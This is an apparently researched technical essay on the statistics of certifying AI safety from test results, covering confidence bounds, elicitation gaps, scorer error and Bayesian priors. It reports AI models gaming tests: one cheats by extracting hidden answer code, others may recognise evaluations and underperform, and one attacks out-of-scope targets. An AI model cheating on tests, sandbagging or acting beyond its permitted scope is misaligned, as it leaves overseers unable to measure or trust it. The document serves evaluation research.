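Such a limit is hard to certify because of a result in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956). As Wasserman (2019) states it, no non-trivial confidence set for a mean is valid for every distribution on the real line. The result holds for any class of distributions in which every member has a finite mean, every real number is the mean of some member, and any mixture of two members is also a member (Chen, 2023, *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*). Chen's notes also apply the result to quantities that cannot be negative, such as damage, for which no non-trivial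 upper bound on the mean exists without further restrictions.

The proof mixes an arbitrary distribution of harm with a rare catastrophe, which occurs with probability π and is large enough to raise the mean by a billion dollars. The smaller π is, the larger the catastrophe has to be. In n trials, the altered distribution produces no catastrophe with probability (1 − π)^n, which approaches 1 as π shrinks, and the record then looks exactly like one from the original distribution. A valid 95% upper bound must exceed the altered mean at least 95% of the time, so it must be nearly as likely to exceed that mean when the data come from the original distribution. The same argument works for any amount in place of a billion dollars, so a bound that is valid for all these distributions must be infinite at least 95% of the time.

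Suppose one output in a million causes a trillion dollars of damage and the rest cause none. The expected harm is a million dollars per output, but there is a 99.95% chance that a test of 500 outputs would find no damage.

The theorem does not apply to success rates because each trial gives 0 or 1, so the mean must lie in that range. The evaluator can put an upper bound on expected harm by assuming a maximum damage per output. After 500 trials without damage, the 95% upper bound on the chance of any damage is about 0.6%, so expected harm is at most 0.6% of the maximum. If the maximum is a trillion dollars, the bound is 6 billion dollars per output, which is valid but too large to be useful. A useful bound requires a much smaller maximum or far more trials, and the maximum has to come from knowledge about the world, such as how much damage physical safeguards would allow. A lower bound on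 expected harm requires no maximum, because the evaluator can count any damage above a chosen level as equal to that level.

Standard software still reports a confidence interval for average harm. *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems* (Romano, 2004) shows that the t-test, the usual test of a mean, has a size of one at every sample size under most statistical models that place few restrictions on the distribution. A test's size is its highest possible rate of false rejections. If large harms are rare enough, almost every sample consists of small, similar values, and the t-test gives a narrow margin of error around an average that is far too low.

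### Many environments at once

An open set can still take an impractical number of trials to verify. Wu and colleagues calculate the number needed when a model will be used in m environments, each with its own distribution of inputs, such as questions from patients or requests from programmers. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average failure rate in each environment, with probability at least 1 − δ that all m estimates are within ε of the true rates.

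Without further assumptions, this takes on the order of m/ε² queries. To prove it, Wu and colleagues let each environment consist of a single input. A hypothetical model's failure rate on each input is either 1/2 + 2ε or 1/2 − 2ε, chosen independently, so results on one input carry no information about the others. Telling the two rates apart takes on the order of 1/ε² queries per input. Estimating only the failure rate in the worst environment takes no fewer queries, since any of the m could be the worst.

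Ignoring constants, testing 100 environments with a margin of one percentage point takes a million queries. Certifying that a failure rate is low takes fewer, because results vary most when the rate is near one half. An evaluator can certify that the rate is below 1% in each of 100 separate environments by running 299 trials in each, or 29,900 in total, with no failures.

When environments share inputs, one result can count towards several of them. In the protocol of Wu and colleagues, the evaluator draws every query z from a single proposal distribution q and uses importance sampling to estimate the failure rate in each environment. For environment i, whose input distribution is p_i, each result gets the weight p_i(z)/q(z), and the average of the weighted results is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. However, if an environment often uses inputs that q rarely produces, a few results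 get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

The χ²-radius V measures this instability. For a given proposal, take the average squared distance of an environment's weights from 1, and find the environment where it is largest. V is the smallest value that any proposal can achieve for this worst environment:

V = min over q of max over i of E[(p_i(z)/q(z) − 1)²], with z drawn from q.

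The number of queries that suffices is then on the order of

(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε².

If all the environments are identical, V is 0. If each one draws evenly from half of a common pool of inputs, a proposal that covers the whole pool evenly gives weights of 0 or 2, so V is at most 1 however many environments there are. For 1,000 such environments and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 20/ε², ignoring constants, instead of the 1,000/ε² for separate environments. If the environments have no inputs in common, V is m − 1 and there is no saving.

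Wu and colleagues prove that the logarithm of m is unavoidable in general. They also show that the number of queries must grow in proportion to V, provided that no environment puts much more weight on very rare inputs than the proposal does. Whether this holds without that condition is an open question.

When environments overlap, an evaluator can cover even infinitely many of them. In one example, the inputs are strings of k bits, each bit is 1 with probability θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 defines an environment. Nearby values of θ produce nearly the same distribution of strings, so the evaluator can test a fine grid of values instead of every value. The number of queries grows only as √k × log(k/εδ) / ε².

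These savings require the evaluator to know how probable each input is in each environment. That is reasonable for bit strings, but nobody can write down the probability of every prompt a hospital's patients might type. Attackers make the problem harder, because an attacker who has found one prompt that works will send it every time, which creates an environment with a single input. If every prompt could be the only input in some environment, these environments don't overlap, and the evaluator must test each prompt separately.

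### Exact correctness

To certify that a model is correct on every input, an evaluator has to rule out even a few failures. Wu and colleagues show how hard this is for Boolean circuits, networks of simple logic gates that turn a string of n bits into a single bit. An output of 1 marks a failure on that input, and the evaluator wants to know the number of failing inputs to within M. Their theorem says that if the number of queries T satisfies

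T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n − 2),

then no method succeeds with probability 2/3 or more on every circuit, once n is large enough and the circuits may be moderately big.

For 40-bit inputs, of which there are about 1.1 trillion, and an M of 500, the inequality allows T to be as large as 274 million.

1. Toss a fair coin. On heads, the model never fails. On tails, pick a random run of 1,001 consecutive inputs, treating each input as a binary number, and let the model fail on exactly those.
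2. Take any evaluator who follows a fixed strategy, which may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. As long as every answer is a pass, the strategy always produces the same list of at most 274 million queries.
3. Each query has roughly a one-in-a-billion chance of falling within the random run. The chance that any of them does is therefore at most about 25%.
4. With probability of at least about 75%, then, the evaluator sees only passes from the failing model, which is also what the perfect model would produce.
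5. The evaluator must give the same estimate in both cases. An estimate of 500 or less is wrong by more than 500 for the model with 1,001 failures. A higher estimate is wrong by more than 500 for the perfect model.
6. Whichever estimate the evaluator gives, it is wrong with probability of at least 3/8, which exceeds the permitted 1/3.

Choosing queries at random does not help, because a randomised strategy is a mixture of fixed strategies, and each fixed strategy fails at least 3/8 of the time against the coin toss.

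The failing model is also very simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies in a range from one number to another, inclusive. This takes a circuit whose size is proportional to n. Knowing that the model is small therefore doesn't help the evaluator, who can make far more queries than it would take to write down the whole circuit and still learn nothing about the failures.

These 1,001 failures raise the failure rate on uniformly random inputs from zero to about 0.9 in a billion, so both models are far below a 1% threshold. An evaluator running 500 random trials would have less than a one-in-two-million chance of seeing a failure. The models are practically the same for ordinary users, but an attacker who knows where the run begins can make one of them fail every time.

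Testing is demanding but feasible for 40-bit inputs. About 3.3 billion random queries would have a 95% chance of hitting at least one of 1,001 failures. An evaluator who knew that the failures were consecutive could test every 1,001st input and be certain to hit one within 1.1 billion queries. But each extra bit doubles these numbers, and prompts are much longer than 40 bits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

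Wu and colleagues proved the theorem for circuits and expect similar results for neural networks and transformers. The theorem applies only to black-box testing. An evaluator who could read the circuit might spot the two comparisons immediately.

### Structure that makes tests generalise

The impossibility depends on how many models the evaluator must consider. Wu and colleagues contrast general circuits with parity functions. For general circuits with 40-bit inputs, 274 million passes were not enough to certify exact correctness. A parity function selects some of the input bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so if the evaluator knows that the model computes some parity function, each random query has a 50% chance of exposing a wrong one. A wrong model passes five random queries only 3.1% of the time,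 so five passes certify exact correctness at 95% confidence.

Parity functions are easy to certify because any two different ones disagree on half of all inputs, so a few random tests will probably expose a wrong one. A language model can answer almost every version of a question correctly and still fail on a few odd phrasings. To certify exact correctness from a handful of tests, a developer would have to show that the model belongs to a class of functions that cannot be wrong on only a few inputs, and the tests alone cannot establish this.

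Evaluators can also supply some of the structure themselves by sampling tasks at random. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives such a certificate for a trained policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions. The evaluator draws tasks independently from a distribution and uses repeated runs to compute a lower bound on the policy's performance on each task. The certificate then gives a lower bound on the probability that the policy will reach a required level of performance on a new task from the same distribution, accounting for both the limited number of tasks and the uncertainty within each one. It requires no assumption about how tasks resemble one another, but it gives no guarantee for a particular task that someone has chosen because it is dangerous.

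Test results can support a claim about a particular unseen task only if there is some link between that task and the tested ones. *Certifiable Evaluation*, by Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, assumes that a few underlying abilities explain all scores. Each model has a vector of r numbers describing its abilities, and each task has one describing how much it relies on each ability. A model's score on a task is the inner product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries) plus random noise. Apart from the noise, a table of many models' scores on many tasks then has rank r, so r well-chosen columns determine all the others.

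Karuturi and colleagues prove that when scores depend on r abilities, a benchmark with fewer than r tasks cannot give a non-trivial certificate for unseen tasks. For example, suppose that scores depend on coding and chemistry, each with an ability between 0 and 1, and the only test weights them equally. A score of 0.6 could come from a model with 1.0 in coding and 0.2 in chemistry, or the reverse. On an unseen task that needs only chemistry, the model could score anything from 0.2 to 1. If abilities had no upper or lower limits, it could get any score. In general, each test gives one equation for the r unknown abilities. With fewer than r equations, some combination of abilities can change without affecting any tested score, and an unseen task may depend on that combination.

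Even with r tasks, the certificate's interval for an unseen task becomes wide when the noise is large or the tested tasks nearly duplicate one another. Karuturi and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm for choosing tasks that cover the abilities well. They applied it to 157 public language models and 86 tasks from six benchmark suites, where they measured an effective rank of 8. Their 95% intervals had actual coverage within 0.8 percentage points of 95% and were half as wide as with randomly chosen tasks.

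An effective rank of 8 may partly reflect which benchmarks people have built. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analyses a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks with 23% of the cells filled. It keeps only one version of each benchmark family because near-duplicates would predict each other almost perfectly, and the low rank would then come from repeated measurement instead of shared ability.

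Predictions also get worse for unusual tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) removed one task at a time from its data, ran 12 models on that task to estimate which skills it required, and then predicted the remaining models' scores. For task types well represented in the data, the correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged above 0.85. Errors were larger for underrepresented tasks such as bAbI, a set of simple reasoning puzzles.

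That is a concern for dangerous capabilities, which ordinary benchmarks may represent poorly. If building a weapon requires a ninth ability that none of the 86 tasks measure, a model's scores on those tasks give no upper bound on that ability. Even for a task that requires only the eight abilities, the prediction is an average score, which would be almost the same whether a model failed on none of a trillion inputs or on 1,001 of them.

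## The step from a tested success rate to what a model can do

The certificates discussed so far concern a success rate under one test procedure. A developer who reports no successes in 500 trials usually wants readers to conclude something broader, namely that the model lacks the dangerous capability. The argument for that conclusion has five premises:

1. The trials are independent, so the success rate under this procedure is below 0.6% at 95% confidence.
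2. The tasks represent what an attacker would attempt, so the rate in real attacks is similar.
3. The scorer is accurate, so the model did not succeed unnoticed.
4. The elicitation was close to the best that an adversary could achieve, so nobody else will get a much higher rate.
5. The model behaves in tests as it does in use, so the rate will not change after release.

Arithmetic can correct for dependent trials and for some scoring errors. The other premises need evidence from outside the record.

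### Fifty tasks run ten times each

Suppose the 500 trials consist of 50 randomly drawn tasks, each run ten times. A model that fails a task once will probably fail it again, so the later runs add little information. The intra-cluster correlation ρ measures this. It is 0 if runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all runs of a task give the same result. Kaur describes the standard correction, which divides the number of trials by the design effect:

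design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of runs per task.

With ten runs per task and a correlation of 0.8 between runs of the same task, the design effect is 8.2, so the 500 trials give about as much information as 61 independent ones. The 95% upper bound for a clean record rises from 0.6% to 4.8%.

Kaur warns that this correction is only a rough approximation. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The two methods give the following bounds for a clean record:

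| Correlation ρ | Effective number of trials | Bound from the effective number | Beta-binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0.60% | 0.60% |
| 0.1 | 263 | 1.13% | 0.85% |
| 0.5 | 91 | 3.2% | 2.0% |
| 0.8 | 61 | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| 1 | 50 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

At a correlation of 0.1, the model passes the 1% threshold under the beta-binomial method but not under the rough method. At 0.8, it fails under both. Under the beta-binomial method, a model with a success rate of exactly 1% and a correlation of 0.8 would have no successes in testing 44% of the time, compared with 0.66% if the trials were independent.

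A clean record cannot be used to estimate ρ because all its results are the same. The evaluator must either take a value from elsewhere, such as another model's results on the same tasks, or assume the worst case and count each task as a single trial. The resulting bound of 5.8% holds for any correlation, since the chance of at least one success in ten runs is never lower than the chance of success in one. Certifying a rate below 1% this way requires 299 different tasks, however often the evaluator runs each one.

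Published results do not always make clear what counts as a trial. Kaur cites the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 held-out prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If each prompt is one trial, the 95% interval for the rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Users receive individual responses, but the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response.

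### Tasks and threats

A phrase that makes the model comply may be too rare to appear in the test, but an attacker who knows it will use it every time. Kaur makes the general point that a test that finds no harm limits the harm rate under the test distribution, but limiting it under the deployment distribution (which reliability engineers call the operational profile) requires an assumption that links the two.

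Kaur also measured how far apart such distributions can be by comparing two benchmarks of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from users of language models. On a measure of shared wording, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A comparison based on meaning gave nearly the same figures. Attacks should look different from ordinary use, so this gap is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it may seem. Checking whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks would take a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of no public one.

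### A scorer that misses successes

Suppose a scorer misses 20% of real successes and never mistakes a failure for a success. The recorded success rate is 0.8 × p, and the evaluator can correct the upper bound on p by dividing it by 0.8. For 500 independent trials with no recorded successes, the bound rises from 0.60% to 0.75%, so the model still passes the 1% threshold. With one recorded success, the bound rises from 0.95% to 1.18%, and the model fails. Certifying a rate below 1% with no recorded successes now takes 373 trials instead of 299.

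The errors compound. If the 500 trials are 50 tasks run ten times each and the evaluator counts each task as one trial, accounting for this scorer's errors raises the bound from 5.8% to 7.3%.

The 20% figure is itself an estimate. If the evaluator tries the scorer on 50 known successes and it catches 40, the 95% lower bound on the share it catches is only 68%. Using 68% raises the bound for the clean record to 0.87%, and the chance that at least one of the two bounds is wrong may be as high as 10%.

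Scorers can also count failures as successes. These false alarms make the model look more dangerous than it is, so an evaluator who only wants an upper bound may ignore them, but they make it harder for safe models to pass. If a scorer wrongly flags 0.5% of failures, a harmless model will average 2.5 recorded successes in 500 trials.

Dividing the measured success rate by 0.8 corrects for scorer error only if the scorer misses 20% of the tested model's successes. A scorer that detects every exploit written in Python but none written in C might miss 20% of one model's successes and all of another's. Scorer error is a bigger problem than this correction suggests for an evaluator who starts from a nearly uninformative set of priors.

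### Cheating and the definition of success

A scorer also needs a rule for what counts as a success, and changing the rule changes what the success rate measures. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, faced this problem in June 2026 while estimating the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

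| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond METR's reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos under METR's usual rule. If cheating counts as success, Sol's time horizon is more than twenty times as long.

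The right rule depends on the threat. Someone who uses a model to break into a computer does not care whether the system's designers intended the route, so counting any route as a success may be right for that threat. That rule would be misleading for research, where there is usually no hidden answer to extract. Counting cheating as failure can understate what a model can do, since a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Discarding cheating attempts leaves a biased sample if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard, and it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

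METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

Sometimes the evaluator can close the loophole and run the task again. After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, an improved detection method flagged 11 answers that a multi-agent version of the model had reached by unintended routes on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches. Anthropic reran those problems with the leaks removed. The model still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting the unintended solutions to those eight problems as failures would have understated what the model could do.

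### Why tests bound capability from below

Let p(e) be the success rate under an elicitation procedure e. In its strongest sense, the model's capability is the best rate that any procedure could achieve:

C = sup p(e), over all procedures e.

Every procedure that an evaluator tests is one of these, so p(e) can't exceed C, and any lower bound on p(e) is also a lower bound on C. An upper bound on p(e) is not necessarily an upper bound on C, because an untested procedure might do better. Running five million trials instead of 500 doesn't change this, since the extra trials only make the estimate of p(e) more precise.

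Lower bounds need some care too. An evaluator who tries 20 prompts and reports the highest observed success rate has selected partly for luck, and should rerun the best prompt on fresh tasks.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argued that tests cannot set upper bounds on what a model can do, and they thought more thorough testing would not change this within the current paradigm. They saw no principled way to tell whether elicitation is optimal, so they did not consider a failure to find a capability strong evidence that the model lacked it. They added that a model with some of the skills for a dangerous task might learn the rest from material in its prompt.

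They considered misuse the easier case because it depends only on capabilities that people can bring out. A misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no human evaluator had found.

Their argument holds for C as defined above, so an evaluator who wants an upper bound has to restrict the set of procedures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, does this by aiming for the score reachable with about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computing effort as a motivated bad actor would put in. Barnett and Thiergart's exception for evaluators who outdo every attacker depends on the same restriction. Evaluators may have that advantage if they alone can fine-tune the model or use a version without safety training, but they lose most of it if the model's weights leak or the developer publishes them. The DeepMind paper acknowledges that there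 will always be some way to improve a model's score, and does not settle how much elicitation is enough.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a capability claim without a description of the elicitation is a claim about a test configuration. It cites 2024 work by METR on certain agentic tasks, where elicitation mattered much more than model version.

Kaur's analysis supports part of Barnett and Thiergart's position. She compares the hypothesis that some elicitation procedure can make a model produce a harmful output with the hypothesis that none can. When the output is rare, a benchmark run with no harmful outputs is almost equally likely under both, so the Bayes factor is about 1 however many prompts the benchmark contains. But her comparison of attack campaigns showed that failed elicitation can be strong evidence when the procedure separates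 unsafe models from acceptable ones.

### Evidence for an upper bound

An evaluator can leave a margin for better elicitation. If no available procedure can raise the success rate by more than a factor of g, the elicitation gap, then the rate under any of those procedures is at most g times the bound from the test. With 500 trials without a success and a threshold of 1%, the evaluator can allow for a gap of only 1.7. Better scaffolding raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%, a factor of about 14. Allowing for a gap that large at the same threshold would take about 4,200 trials without a success.

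Past gaps are a guide to future ones only if the new model resembles the old ones. If an evaluator has measured the gap for 19 earlier models and the new model can be treated as another random draw from the same group, there is at most a 5% chance that its gap is larger than all of theirs. That assumption is hard to defend when models and elicitation methods change every few months. A measured gap also includes only the improvements people have found so far. And a multiplying factor may be the wrong way to describe the change, because adding a missing tool can turn a task the model never completes into one it always completes.

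A safety judgement can also hold despite fairly poor elicitation if the model's measured ability is far below the level where the danger starts. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement. If the danger started at an illustrative horizon of 40 hours, better elicitation would have to increase even the top of that range almost sevenfold to reach it. This argument requires a defensible figure for where the danger starts.

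Fine-tuning studies test the gap between a model's success rate and its ability more directly, by training the model on examples of the dangerous task and then testing it again. If the success rate stays low after more training than an attacker could afford, this is good evidence for an upper bound on what such attackers could get the model to do. The training may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing an old one, but that makes the test stricter. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the method needs examples, so it cannot bring out an ability to find kinds of software flaw that no human has discovered.

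An evaluator can also try the elicitation procedure on the reference models that Kaur recommends. If the procedure elicits the capability in all of 20 independent models known to have it, the 95% upper bound on the chance of missing it in another such model is 13.9%. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build reference models but almost never report this rate. The bound applies to the model under test only if its capability is about as easy to elicit as theirs.

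Since 2025, some developers have dealt with the missing upper bound by assuming the model has the capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says it is difficult to be fully confident whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic therefore treats the model as if it can and applies the corresponding protections.

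Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 does not cross the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some, but other evidence indicated that Mythos 5 was still more capable in this domain. The conclusion follows only if Mythos 5 is also below the threshold and better elicitation of Opus 5 would not reverse the ranking.

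### Behaviour in tests and in use

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use because it expects to be graded, or worse because it believes its actions have no real consequences. In a capability test it may deliberately underperform, so the results understate what it can do. Anthropic checked 850 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Opus 5 and generally saw no sign of underperformance that would have affected the results.

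Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models can tell test transcripts from transcripts of real use when asked. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a model gives a random test transcript a higher "test" score than a random transcript of real use, with ties counting half. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed model families, the newest model scored highest. The choice of questions could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, and models rated transcripts as more or less test-like depending on which model had written them. Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly.

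A model that can recognise a test when asked may not raise the possibility unprompted. The UK AI Security Institute, whose results appear in Anthropic's system card, found that Opus 5 could tell real deployment data from synthetic reproductions with 95% accuracy when asked to compare the two. But the model mentioned that it might be in a test in only 9.8% of the institute's evaluation runs where it wasn't asked. The institute attributes this low rate mainly to new methods for making its scenarios realistic.

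Rates of evaluation awareness also vary between tests of the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests for deception and sabotage, the outside evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra's rates of evaluation awareness were 41.1% and 50.6% at two levels of reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

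A record with no failures can be much weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises some trials as tests. Suppose a model recognises half of 500 trials, always behaves safely in those, and behaves in the others as it would in use. If the recognised trials are no more or less dangerous than the rest, only the other 250 are informative, and the 95% upper bound on the failure rate in use is 1.2% instead of 0.6%. Certifying a rate below 1% requires at least 299 unrecognised trials, so the model can recognise at most 40% of the 500. If it recognises all of them, the evaluator can't bound its failure rate in use.

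Evaluators cannot measure how often a model recognizes a test just by counting the trials in which it mentions one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open-weight models with linear probes, which look for a pattern in a model's internal activations. The probes separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, yet at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no awareness of a test. For individual prompts, the correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote was never stronger than 0.19.

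The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and another that found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalises awareness of evaluation significantly more than earlier models did, but with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research suggesting that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. If so, a high recognition score does not show that a model's test results are misleading.

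In one of the UK institute's tests of Astra, it is unclear whether awareness of being tested would make the model look more or less dangerous. The model worked on simulated cybersecurity challenges in which it appeared to have internet access. It attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled the internet out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes this, the test overstates the danger in real use. However, the institute notes that in earlier security incidents, other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of scope.

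Evaluators can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had Astra produce a new final turn with simulated tools. When GPT-5.6 Sol was asked to pick the real version from each pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol on the same tasks, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test. The improvement therefore isn't explained by the models saying they were being tested, although Astra might still have recognised the tests without saying so.

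## Bayesian updating when a hypothesis is a set of distributions

Even when the trials are independent, the scorer is accurate and the tasks are the right ones, a test record alone does not give the probability that a model's success rate is below 1%. Bayes' rule needs the probability of the record under "below 1%", and that hypothesis covers a whole range of rates. To get a single number, the evaluator has to average over the range:

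P(record | p below 1%) = ∫ L(p) × w(p) dp, over rates from 0 to 1%.

Here L(p) is the likelihood, and w(p) is a prior within the set, which gives the rates below 1% weights that sum to one. The hypothesis "1% or above" needs its own weights. The trials determine L(p) but not w(p).

### How widely the Bayes factor can vary

The probability of the data under each hypothesis is a weighted average of the likelihoods at its rates, so it stays within their range whatever the weights are. Rates below 1% give 500 clean trials a probability above 0.66%, and rates of 1% or more give a probability of 0.66% or less. A clean record therefore always favours "below 1%", but by an unknown amount, because the Bayes factor depends on the weights. The factor comes arbitrarily close to 1 if all the weight on both sides lies next to the threshold, and it has no upper limit, because a rate near 100% would almost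 never produce a clean record.

One success in 500 can count for or against safety, depending on how the evaluator weights the rates within each hypothesis. The probability of exactly one success is zero at a rate of zero, peaks at 37% at a rate of 0.2%, drops to 3.3% at the 1% threshold and approaches zero again as the rate nears 100%, so the Bayes factor can be anything from zero to infinity. One success counts against safety if the unsafe weight lies close to 1% and the safe weight lies on rates below about 1 in 15,000. An evaluator might choose such weights if they believe that a model either lacks a necessary piece of knowledge, and so almost never succeeds, or has it and succeeds fairly often.

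The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of "below 1%" for three choices of weights, spread evenly over the ranges shown.

| Safe rates | Unsafe rates | No successes in 500 | One success in 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1% | 1% to 100% | 15,000 | 2,400 |
| 0.5% to 1% | 1% to 2% | 23 | 13 |
| 0 to 0.001% | 1% to 2% | 770 | 0.32 |

An evaluator who starts with even odds that the rate is below 1%, and then sees a clean record, ends up 99.99% sure of it with the first choice of weights and 96% sure with the second. An evaluator who starts at 10% ends up 99.9% and 72% sure, respectively.

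Most of the gap between 15,000 and 23 comes from the unsafe hypothesis. Spreading its weight evenly from 1% to 100% puts 91% of it on rates above 10%, where 500 clean trials are practically impossible. The clean record then refutes a hypothesis that mostly describes models far more capable than anyone suspected, but it is much weaker evidence against a rate of 1.5%.

That worry can be reasonable. If the previous model had a measured rate of 0.8%, its successor may well be just above or just below the threshold. The one-sided test passes the clean record without using any weights, but it gives no probability for this particular model.

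### Hierarchical priors and HiBayES

One Bayesian reply is to estimate the prior from related results. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that does this for AI evaluations. Each group of tasks has its own success rate, and these rates are modelled as draws from a shared distribution. The analyst estimates the centre and spread of that distribution together with the individual rates. Estimates for groups with few results therefore also use data from the other groups, which statisticians call partial pooling.

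In one example, Luettgau and colleagues analysed 1,257 coding answers and 6,768 reasoning answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. They estimated its success rate at 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). Their estimate of overall performance lies midway between these two rates, whereas a plain average over all the answers would mostly reflect reasoning, which had five times as many questions.

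Several models attempted each of the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, ten times. On most tasks, the models either passed every time or failed every time. A beta-binomial model fitted these results better than one without separate pass rates for each task.

Hierarchical methods can be a clear improvement when prompts resemble one another. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray group similar prompts and use a hierarchical model to correct for their similarity. They report that this reduces mean absolute error by 4% to 73% on benchmarks of resistance to attack.

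A hierarchical model still needs a prior at its top level. In the coding and reasoning example, Luettgau and colleagues put a standard normal prior on the overall centre of the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). Taken alone, this prior puts 95% of its weight on success rates between 12% and 88%, which suits an ordinary benchmark. It puts only about 2 parts in a million on rates below 1%. An evaluator who used it for a dangerous capability would be 61% sure that the rate was below 1% after seeing no successes in 500 trials, and 45% sure after seeing one success in 500.

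The full model in that example adds two more sources of spread, which raise the prior weight below 1% to about 1 in 8,000 and the probability after a clean record to about 95%. These terms determine whether the AI model looks safe here, though most analysts would regard them as technical details.

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) criticises HiBayES for using non-informative priors that leave no room for an evaluator's knowledge. For low thresholds the problem is closer to the opposite, because the standard normal prior gives very little probability to rates below 1%. Luettgau and colleagues call their priors "mildly informative" and recommend simulating results from a prior before using it, which would expose the problem. To fix it, however, the evaluator has to decide how much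 weight to give low rates, which the hierarchy was supposed to determine.

The same difficulty arises if the evaluator puts a prior over priors. Giving equal weight to the first two rows of the table produces a Bayes factor of 175 for the clean record. Giving 90% of the weight to the near-threshold row reduces it to 40. Results from related models can help set these weights, but then someone has to judge how closely related the models are.

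The framework's rule for declaring two models equivalent is also risky in a safety case. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that two models perform equally well if one model's 95% interval lies entirely inside the other's. But an interval can contain another because it is based on little data. With a uniform prior, one success in 20 trials gives an interval of roughly 1% to 24%. By this rule, the model would be equivalent both to one with a precisely measured rate of 5% and to one with a precisely measured rate of 15%.

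### Reference priors

Another reply is to use a reference prior, a default that comes from a formal rule instead of anyone's opinion. For model evaluation, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses a default Dirichlet prior over the possible grades of an answer. When the only grades are pass and fail, this becomes a beta distribution for the success rate. *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies Bayesian methods to such two-grade data, with a judge marking each output as harmful or harmless.

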